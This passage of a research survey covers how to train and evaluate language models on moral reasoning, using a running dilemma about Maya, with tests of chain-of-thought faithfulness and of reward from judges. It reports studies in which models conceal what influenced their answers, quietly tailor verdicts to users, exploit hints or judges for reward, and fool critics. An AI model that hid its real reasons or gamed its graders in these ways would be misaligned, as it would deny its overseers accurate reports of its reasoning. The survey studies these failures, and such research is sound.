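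The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has said. The choice of dilemmas may have encouraged this, because Z3 had removed every case in which someone could fulfill both duties. Looking for a compromise or questioning whether the conflict was real could therefore never lead to a better answer. A model trained on such cases gets no practice at noticing that Maya no longer faces a dilemma once Tom hands over his keys.

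### Changing the dilemmas and the training

In the main experiment, training corrected only the visible answer, not the chain of thought. One variation corrected both. Another kept the original method but replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a language model invented.

Both variations reduced order effects about as much as the main experiment, but neither reduced siding with the narrator. Both models sided with the narrator more often than the main model did, by 3.7 points after training on the chain of thought and by 4.6 points with invented dilemmas. So the failure doesn't depend on either of these choices.

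The invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes in style at nearly full strength. The model's pronouncements therefore probably didn't come from nineteenth-century novelists, and the reward is a more likely source. Training on the chain of thought weakened the changes in style and recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on fables. But the model trained this way accepted the user's framing even more often than the main model did.

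### Four examples instead of training

The four worked examples made the untrained model more consistent than 24 hours of training did. Even four randomly chosen examples reduced order effects to 4.3%. The model could evidently give stable verdicts before training, so reinforcement learning probably drew out this behavior rather than taught it.

The chosen examples also reduced siding with the narrator from 45.3% to 26.8%, while random examples slightly increased it. The model could therefore side with the narrator less often, but rewarding good arguments didn't make it do so. The chosen examples may have worked partly by making the model harsher, since the share of replies that validated the user fell from 98.1% to 3.7%. They also made the model accept the user's framing much more often and call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

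Without this comparison, a developer could have mistaken the fall in order effects for a new skill in moral reasoning. Four examples take almost no effort to try, so it makes sense to try them before training and to credit the trained model only with improvements the examples can't produce.

### What might work better

The experiment used one small model, and each version of the training ran only once, so another run might give somewhat different results. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may be better judges. The model also graded itself throughout, and no run used a separate, fixed judge, so it is unclear whether the problem was self-judging or rewarding argument quality in general.

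Self-judging can work. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports better results on hard medical tasks when a model graded itself against rubrics, although the only benchmark was HealthBench. The graders in that study and in the work on research plans used requirements specific to each case, while DeepMind's judge used a general list of good qualities. A specific requirement, such as checking whether Maya has a gentler option, gives the judge less room to reward a confident tone. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains their results.

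A developer could also use the dilemmas DeepMind discarded. In the first batch of 130 invented cases, Z3 found 20 in which a person could fulfill both duties. The developer could mix such cases with genuine dilemmas and reward the model for distinguishing them. This would supply correct answers for step 3 without anyone having to settle step 4. People would still have to check the logical statements, because Z3 would accept "only telling will work" even if the story established only that telling would work.

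## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A model could write a flawless rationale for Maya's case after reaching its verdict in some other way, as people often do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* raises this concern about moral justifications in general: if they don't causally affect a model's choices, grading them reveals little about how the model chooses. Researchers therefore test faithfulness separately, by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes.

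Whether the reasons drive the verdict is a different question from whether they are good reasons. In Maya's case, a model that concludes she may tell the employer could be in any of four situations:

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **They drive the verdict** | The model works out that nothing short of telling would protect the children, and so decides that Maya may tell | The model accepts the altered step 3, which shows only that telling would work, and so decides that Maya may tell |
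| **They don't drive the verdict** | The model decides as soon as the prompt mentions children, then writes the sound rationale | The model decides as soon as the prompt mentions children, then writes the flawed rationale |

Correcting a bad reasoning step should change a model's verdicts in cases where the step matters, provided the model faithfully follows its stated reasons. If the model reaches a sensible view first and justifies it afterward, the correction may change only the written rationale.

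### Planting a hint

The best-known test asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasons should mention the hint. The score is

$$\text{hint score} = \frac{\text{answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge it}}{\text{answers that switch to the hint}}.$$

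If the model switches 40 answers and acknowledges the professor in 10 of the rationales for them, the score is 25%. In *CRoS* (2026), the hints always suggest wrong answers to questions that the model otherwise gets right. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They planted biases in prompts, for example by putting the right option in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it.

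*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought is faithful. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised acknowledgment rates modestly before they leveled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

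Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and got scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some of the variation between studies may come from the grading, since three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Which text the grader reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of hint-influenced cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8%, neither did. A grader who read only the visible answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases.

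### Hints about contested questions

The hint test also works in ethics and politics because it requires a change in the model's verdict, not an answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's outlook, such as whether the user favored utilitarian or deontological ethics. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers counted only cases where the model took a stance with the information but not without it.

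Their standard is stricter than a mention of the hint. A model can note that the user is a utilitarian and then argue for the utilitarian verdict as if the arguments alone had led there. The chain of thought therefore has to record a decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then

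$$\text{unreported tailoring} = F(1 - V).$$

With $F$ at 50% and $V$ at 30%, the model would follow the preference without recording the decision in 35% of cases.

All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the prompt stated the preference outright than when they had to infer it from material such as emails. They also did so more often when the information came in the user's message than when it came from a software tool. The second gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

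Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, since each topic had two sides and the answers followed the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. A model that agreed by chance would not have decided to follow the preference, so it would have no such decision to record. But chance is a poor explanation for the gaps, because the models were given the same text whether it came from the user or a tool.

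### Cutting the reasoning short

Other tests leave the question alone and change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stopped a model's chain of thought after each sentence and made it answer immediately. If $v_k$ is the verdict after $k$ of the $n$ steps, a simple score is

$$\text{cut score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}(v_k \neq v_n),$$

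the share of early verdicts that differ from the final one. Suppose a model says that Maya must keep the secret when it has written no steps or only step 1, and that she may tell from step 2 onward. Two of the four early verdicts differ from the final one, so the score is 0.5. A score of zero would suggest that the model had its verdict before it wrote anything.

On a similar scale, Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 on algebra problems and 0.02 on easy science questions. It got 96% of the science questions right with or without reasoning, so it hardly needed the reasoning. Written steps can also change some answers without improving accuracy, which fell from 71% to 66% with reasoning on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

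Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, to test whether the model benefited only from the extra computation that longer text allows. The dots didn't improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the wording didn't encode useful information beyond its meaning.

### Inserting an error

In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one step of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. They scored the test by the share of inserted errors that changed the final answer.

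Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) used this test to study how difficulty affects faithfulness. They took questions that small models had answered correctly, corrupted one reasoning step, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of inserted errors that led to a wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school math | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
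|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama depended more on their written reasoning when the task was harder for them. The math problems received a different kind of error from the others, but this doesn't explain the trend. When Jia and Mu put numerical errors into difficult arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the errors led Gemma to a wrong answer. The 40.9% figure is probably too high, because the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong. Two people who read a random sample put the rates at 0%, 15% and 24%, in the same order.

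A low score on this test is ambiguous because a model that uses its reasoning well enough to correct a bad step gets the same score as one that ignores what it has written. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, may have resisted errors because it had learned to check its work.

### An error in Maya's case

The altered step 3 has to be tested in the version of the story in which Tom has agreed to stop driving and handed over his keys. In the original story, a model that relied on the altered step completely would still conclude that Maya may tell, so a researcher would learn nothing. Suppose the model's own rationale for the version with the keys concludes that Maya should keep her promise. The researcher keeps the first two steps, inserts "Telling the employer would make certain that Tom does not drive, so Maya cannot both keep her promise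 and protect the children" as step 3, and lets the model continue.

| What the model does next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Concludes that Maya may tell | The flawed step drove the verdict |
| Objects that Tom has already stopped driving, and keeps its verdict | The model noticed the flaw |
| Passes over the step and keeps its verdict | The verdict came from somewhere else, or the model corrected the flaw silently |

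The last two can be hard to distinguish. When Jia and Mu gave a judge model four versions of its instructions, the share of harmless errors it labeled as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. The instructions did not affect how many errors produced a wrong answer, so it is safer to count changes of verdict.

Models also change their verdicts for no obvious reason, so the researcher needs a baseline. Suppose the flawed step changes the verdict in 20 of 50 attempts, and a harmless rewording of the model's own step changes it in 3 of 50. The flawed step's effect is then 40% − 6%, or 34 percentage points. That difference would be evidence that the model follows its written reasons, even when they are flawed.

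### Swapping in someone else's argument

*MoReBench* includes a larger intervention on moral questions. The researchers took 30 dilemmas for which experts had written good arguments on both sides. They recorded which action each of three models chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's. When the expert argued for the other action, the models changed their choice 81% to 92% of the time. When the expert argued for the action the model had chosen, the models changed their choice 1% to 10% of the time. The score is the difference between these rates, which was about 80 percentage points for each model.

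The researchers conclude that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting. The baseline makes it unlikely that the models were just reacting to unfamiliar prose, so the content of the chain of thought clearly can determine the choice. However, this doesn't show that a model's own reasoning normally does so. A model that usually settles on a choice before writing anything might still accept a 500-word argument placed in its chain of thought. It might even copy the expert's conclusion without following the argument.

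The result also doesn't show that the models respond to the quality of reasons. Both experts' arguments were good, so changing sides could be reasonable. The deliberately weak arguments that the same group of experts wrote for the rubric tests would make a useful comparison. If a model changed sides as often for weak arguments as for strong ones, it would be following its written reasons without judging them.

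### When a missing hint misleads

Rationales look much less faithful in hint tests than in tests that swap the arguments. One explanation is that a rationale can help produce the verdict even when it leaves something out. Suppose a prompt mentions an ethics professor who thinks Maya must keep the secret. The model might argue from the value of promises and reach the professor's verdict through that argument. If the rationale never mentioned the professor, the hint test would count it as unfaithful, even though the written argument affected the verdict.

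Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these routes by mixing prompts and reasoning. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose a model originally gives "keep the secret" a probability of 0.2. Adding the professor to the prompt but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.1. Leaving the professor out but inserting the reasoning written under the professor's influence raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.3. Most of the influence would then pass through the written reasons.

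Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect of a professor's hint for all three small models and all three sets of questions in their main experiment, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When they sampled 16 rationales per question, one model acknowledged the professor at least once in almost 90% of cases, but the other two did so in less than 50%. Sampling more rationales made little difference when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting. Some omissions therefore look like incomplete reporting, but a reader usually sees only one rationale, and it can still leave out the influence that mattered most.

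Hint tests may understate faithfulness most when the task is hard. A typical hint gives away the answer, and a model can adopt it without working anything out. The model needs written steps much more when it must add 16 numbers or compare 20 letters from 1914. Lanham and colleagues found that models changed their answers after reasoning more often on long sums than on short ones. A low score for acknowledging a hint, such as a professor's opinion, is therefore weak evidence about reasoning the model needs to complete a task.

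How hard a task is depends on the model. On seven of the eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues' largest model changed its answer after reasoning less often than a 13-billion-parameter model did. The leading models of late 2026 can probably reach a verdict on Maya's short story without writing out their reasons first. They might depend more on their written reasons if the fact about Tom's keys appeared among conflicting statements in a long file.

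### What training does to faithfulness

Training on answers can weaken the connection between reasons and verdicts. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this with two scores. Causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, is a graded version of the cut score:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

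Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as the difference between them grows. The other score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether the reasoning is enough to determine the answer without the question. A second model receives the reasoning with the answer removed and predicts the answer both with and without the question. SR is the share of cases in which its two predictions agree.

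The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct final answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR fell on 17. On puzzles where both ended up low, a copy trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average than the model trained with reasoning. On the other puzzles, the model trained with reasoning did 18 points better. The model had apparently learned to solve some puzzles without relying on its chain of thought.

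Yu and colleagues then chose eight puzzles with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on expert reasoning before the reinforcement learning. The expert was o3-mini, a stronger model that they asked to explain each solution as if teaching a student, so this was rationale distillation. They left out the final answers. The approximate scores after reinforcement learning were:

| Expert examples | CIR | SR |
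|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. On a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model had been writing vague plans, but after fine-tuning it wrote out the grid after each operation. Its answers came to depend on what it wrote, so the examples changed more than its style. Since 64 examples were enough for most of the gain, the model could probably already carry out the operations and only had to learn to write them down. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both scores without lowering accuracy, and required no expert examples.

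Expert rationales might not have the same effect in ethics. A small model can't easily rearrange a grid in one step, so writing out the intermediate grids helps it get the reward. But the model can guess whether Maya may tell the employer without using any of the four steps. Fine-tuning might then teach it to write the steps without training it to rely on them.

Training a model to choose better chess moves can make its choices follow its stated analysis less often. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained Qwen3-8B to compare candidate moves, estimate each one's chance of winning, and choose the best. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final move then raised its accuracy from 21% to 53%. But the share of positions in which it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 96% to 72%, and its estimates got worse. When the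 researchers also rewarded accurate intermediate claims, as checked by a chess program, the model chose equally good moves and followed its own analysis 98% of the time.

### Judging the reasons separately

Ethicists have no equivalent of the chess program. CIR and SR don't need an answer key, so a developer could calculate both for Maya's case. But the altered rationale could score high on both even though its inference is bad, because a model might rely on it completely and a second model could work out from it that Maya may tell.

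People therefore have to judge whether the reasons are good, and their own verdicts can bias that judgment. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers with 400 moral scenarios that included images. The researchers damaged the models' reasoning by leaving out a consideration, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Readers often overlooked the flaws when they agreed with the verdict. The altered step 3 has the first kind of flaw, since it leaves out the gentler alternatives. Graders who think Maya must keep her promise may be more likely to notice this, so a developer should include some of them even if most ethicists think she may tell.

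## Trying the method on questions whose answers are withheld

A developer who trains a model on expert rationales or a judge's scores usually can't find out whether the model's verdicts improved. One remedy is to try the method on questions that have known answers. The developer trains the model without seeing the answers, and someone else uses them only to score the finished model. If training raised the judge's scores but not the model's accuracy, the model has probably learned to please the judge.

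Developers must keep the answers out of every decision, not just the reward. Using them to discard bad rationales, as Zhu and colleagues did, or to pick the best-scoring version of the model would give developers help they wouldn't have in ethics. The model also mustn't already know the answers, which rules out most famous texts and events.

### Hidden answers in the humanities

Several kinds of scholarly question could work:

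| Task | Hidden answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a missing passage | An intact copy of the text | Different wordings may be equally good |
| Date or attribute a document | A postmark or a payment record | Spelling and vocabulary may give the answer away |
| Predict what a later-found source says | The source | The source may be wrong about what happened |

Filling a gap in a passage tests reasoning best when the missing words complete an argument, as they do in many of the gap-filling questions in *Chronologic*. Dating a document can be much easier, because a model may recognize the style of a decade without weighing any other evidence.

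Predicting a source comes closest to what historians do when they explain an event. Suppose an archive holds twelve unpublished letters about a fire at a mill in 1843. The archivist seals the twelfth, which names the person who locked the door. A model trained on historians' rationales about other events reads the remaining eleven and gives a probability $p$ that the sealed letter blames the overseer. A standard way to score it is

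$$\text{error} = (p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the letter blames the overseer and 0 if it doesn't. A model that answers 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a model that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Eloquence can't improve this score. A single letter would reveal little, so the test would need many archives, and it should ask what each letter claims, not what really happened.

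A similar test could check part of a moral rationale. An organizer could collect real cases where someone considered breaking a confidence, hide how each ended, and ask whether a gentler option worked. That would test the kind of judgment in Maya's step 3, but no record of how the cases ended could settle the claim in step 4 that preventing deaths outweighs keeping a secret.

### A contest to pick out the expert's answer

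Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried something similar in *Escaping the Verifier*, mostly in mathematics. Their method, RARO, trains a model on experts' answers without a program that marks answers right or wrong. The same language model acts as answerer and critic. As the answerer, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's, without seeing the answerer's reasoning or knowing who wrote which answer, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie.

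On the mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

| Critic's decision | Answerer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the model's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The critic therefore does best by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Suppose that in ten comparisons it picks the expert's answer three times and the answerer's twice, and declares five ties. The answerer's average reward is (2 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.5, and the critic's is (3 + 5 × 0.55) / 10 = 0.575. Training improves both roles together, so the answerer faces a critic that gets better at telling its answers from the expert's.

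Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Countdown is a version of the Game of 24, with expert answers from GPT-5. DeepMath is a collection of varied and often difficult math problems. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and the original poem was the expert's answer. GPT-5 also judged the results.

They compared RARO with four other ways of using the same expert answers and with ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. The table gives the percentage of math problems solved and the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

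| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Imitate expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Imitate expert answers, with rationales the untrained model wrote for them | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Learn to prefer expert answers to the model's own | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward reasoning that makes the expert answer more probable | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
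| Reward correct answers | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not possible |

RARO beat every method that didn't use a checker. On Countdown, it achieved 94% of the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers, but only 60% on DeepMath. One likely reason is that anyone can check a Countdown answer with a little arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. If so, the method may do even worse on questions where experts struggle to check an answer.

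The Countdown model seems to have learned more than the form of an answer. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried and rejected 19 combinations before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as Cai and colleagues let it reason at greater length, while the model that imitated answers stayed at 40.7%. Nobody had shown it examples of this kind of search, and the critic couldn't reward the search directly.

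However, the answers were only partly withheld in this test. The experts' answers in the mathematical tasks were correct, so the training data contained the right answer to every training problem, and only the test problems were new. Cai and colleagues also used validation scores to choose which version of each model to test. A developer working on Maya's case would have neither advantage, because some of the ethicists' essays might be wrong and nobody could say which version of the model was best. A closer test would replace some of the correct answers with mistakes that real experts have made.

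### Whether the critic could reward style

A critic that has to recognize an expert's answer could judge by the quality of the answer or by the expert's mannerisms. In mathematics, the answers were so short that the critic mostly had to judge by quality. In one Countdown comparison, where both answers were bare formulas, the critic calculated that one came to 24 and the other to 87, and chose the one that came to 24.

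Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose among the model's attempts at new problems, comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament. With 16 attempts per DeepMath problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. A critic that had only learned how experts write would have been little help, because the same model wrote every attempt.

The tournament was much less useful for poetry. GPT-5 still preferred the model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, and the average score it gave the poems rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The model's poems may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the critic may have been poor at judging them. The critic's published reasoning about two poems on sudden death suggests the second explanation, because it cites "a more static and inventive feeling" as a strength of one poem without clearly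 explaining why that poem is better.

The answerer also learned to fool the critic. When Cai and colleagues stopped showing the critic answers from earlier in training, the answerer cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. On DeepMath, the smallest model's accuracy then reached only 35.4%, compared with 41.3% under the full method. They could measure this loss because DeepMath's answers can be checked, whereas for poetry they would have had only another judge's opinion.

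For Maya's case, a developer would have to decide what counts as the answer. If it is only "she may tell," the critic has almost nothing to examine, and the model can match the ethicist without good reasons. If it is the whole rationale, the critic can examine step 3, but it can also recognize the ethicist by a favorite phrase. The mathematical results show that a critic can learn to check substance when style doesn't help, but not whether it would learn to use substance or style when both are available.

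### When approval and correctness separate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of training on approval with answers withheld. The researchers trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then had people with limited time judge the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long stories. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed, and people became worse at noticing wrong answers.

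A later attempt to replicate part of this study failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original training code had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but couldn't check them. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

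Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model, and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they took the stories away again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, so access to the stories made a large difference. But even without the stories, accuracy didn't fall as approval rose, which suggests the original result also depended on something other than the missing stories. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment.

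This matters for anyone training a model on historical arguments. A judge who grades an essay about the mill fire without reading the letters is in the same position as the model that couldn't see the stories. Giving the judge the sources would obviously help there, but it doesn't help much in Maya's case, because the judge already has the whole story and the difficulty is deciding what follows from it.

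A judge's approval can rise without accuracy improving, even when the judge sees the full question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on math problems using only a weaker model's approval. Accuracy on hidden answers peaked at 72.6%, then fell while approval kept rising. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near it for much longer. Rewarding correct answers instead gave 77.3%. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used much smaller models and found that judges accepted more answers during training while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

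However, rewarding approval can sometimes improve mathematics about as much as rewarding correct answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on open-ended conversations, using a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. Its score on a standard math test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% after training on math problems with known answers. Both rewards most likely drew out an ability the model already had, since they produced nearly the same improvement despite being so different.

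These results are compatible, because the model that Kenton and colleagues trained on approval alone also improved before it got worse. In practice, the difficulty is knowing when to stop training. A developer training a model on historical arguments could mix in some questions whose answers are withheld and stop when the model's score on them begins to fall. Those questions would then have influenced the training, so the final test would need a separate set.

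Kenton and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to subjective questions, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Even in mathematics, they measured only whether the final answer was correct.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

If a method of reasoning does well on questions with answers, perhaps people should trust it on questions without them. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, presents a proposal of this kind from the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three steps:

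1. Train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions, for instance, and another on simple theories.
2. Find out which does best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. Ask the winner, or a mix of the best few, about philosophy.

The plan depends on the premise that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could be false, since success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require starting from the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the plan still gets "about as close as we can get" to the right answers. That is a reason to prefer the plan to the alternatives, but it isn't evidence for the premise.

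A contest on checkable questions also can't show which of two methods is better if they differ only on uncheckable ones. Suppose two AIs are equally good at mathematics and forecasting, but one treats the intuition that promises are binding as strong evidence, while the other treats it as a habit to explain away. They might disagree about Maya, and the contest would give no reason to favor either. Adding sealed letters and missing passages would bring the contest closer to philosophy, since they require judgments about motives and testimony, but the two AIs could still tie.

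AI's success in mathematics gives some idea of how far skill at checkable reasoning transfers to other fields. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that OpenAI released 337 AI-generated results on open problems in October, which took an average of about three hours of computing each. If that skill transferred freely, models this strong should be making comparable progress in philosophy.

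The evidence for transfer is mixed. *MoReBench* found that scores in mathematics didn't predict scores on moral dilemmas, and Cooper and colleagues found that the "thinking" mode that helps so much in mathematics did little for rating philosophical critiques. Both studies tested models from 2025. Yin and colleagues found partial transfer from mathematics to open-ended conversation. Training on math problems raised their model's average win rate in two conversation tests from 15% to 47%, but training on conversations raised it to 70%. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 48%, so adding more such questions doesn't seem to close the gap. The conversation tests measured which responses a judge model preferred, which is not the same as measuring how well a model reasons about philosophy.

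Some of philosophy may benefit from mathematical ability anyway. Weinberg points out that many philosophical questions are solvable in principle, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. He adds that most of philosophy's "solutions" are conclusions that follow from certain assumptions. An AI could work out exactly which views about promises permit Maya to tell the employer, but someone would still have to decide which of those views to accept.

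### Graders that train better graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes grading in stages. People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could use their grades to train AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders would assess how well an AI reasons, not whether they agree with its conclusion.

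The ladder works only if each generation can recognize work better than its own. Kenton and colleagues tested something like one rung and found that, without a critic, the weaker judge's approval became a poor guide to accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that judges who heard only one side erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. Such errors would pass up the ladder as praise for arguments that don't deserve it. Even a reliable grader might not be enough over many rungs. If each rung had an independent 95% chance of preserving the standard, the standard would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rungs.

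The debate results also suggest that giving every grader a critic could strengthen the ladder. A developer could test the whole ladder in mathematics by running several generations without answers, then scoring each one against the withheld answers. This would show whether errors accumulate or later generations correct them, at least where errors can be measured.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests treating agreement between separately trained models as a sign of truth. Agreement is good evidence only if the models would make different mistakes. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judge models make many of the same ones. Most of the other judges rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that one judge rejected, but only 16% to 36% of the right answers that it accepted. Models trained by a judge also partly inherited its blind spots. In one test, models whose judge rejected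 certain answers refused to give them more often than models whose judge accepted them, by 11 or 17 percentage points depending on the model. Several AIs that agree about Maya may therefore have learned the same bias.

Another worry is that better reasoning might never settle the question. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers, in which case the ladder could produce brilliant defenders of both views. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophers do know some substantive things that logic alone doesn't settle, such as that the external world is real, and that AIs may be able to know them in the same way people do. This gives reason for hope about some questions, but little guidance about which ones.

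### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that AIs will need to extend human concepts to cases that people have never faced. For example, an AI trying to avoid manipulating anyone might predict that a person will answer "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another. It can't settle the matter by asking the person what counts as manipulation, because its choice of wording could influence that answer too. Carlsmith wants AIs to handle such cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection, whether or not an objectively correct answer exists.

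Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. Superintelligent AIs will probably be able to, so the harder problem is getting them to do it. Carlsmith also explains why philosophy may be unusually hard to supervise. Developers can practice grading long-range forecasts by grading shorter ones first, and can practice grading safety arguments on less dangerous systems. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides comparable feedback, because people can observe that philosophers have come to agree but not that they are right.

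The proposed remedies include collecting excellent human examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new case in practice, and studying how AIs' views change when they have a chance to reflect. A rationale for Maya's case from someone who faced such a choice might therefore be more useful than a journal article about promises.

The most doubtful assumption in this approach is that reflection leads people to definite conclusions. Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy. A single person could also reach different conclusions depending on which cases they considered first. The order of cases affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study even when they were made to pause and reflect, though the sustained reflection Carlsmith has in mind might reduce this effect more than a short pause.

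Researchers can collect and withhold people's reflective judgments, which they cannot do with moral truth. Ten ethicists could record their first reactions to Maya's case, discuss it for a month, and then seal their final verdicts. A model shown only the first reactions would have to predict the verdicts and the objections that changed people's minds. Repeating the exercise with the cases in a different order would show whether the ethicists' reflection leads to a stable answer. A good score would be evidence of the model's capability but not its disposition, because a model can predict how ethicists would reason without reasoning that way in its own decisions.

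## A test plan for telling reasoning from scholarly form

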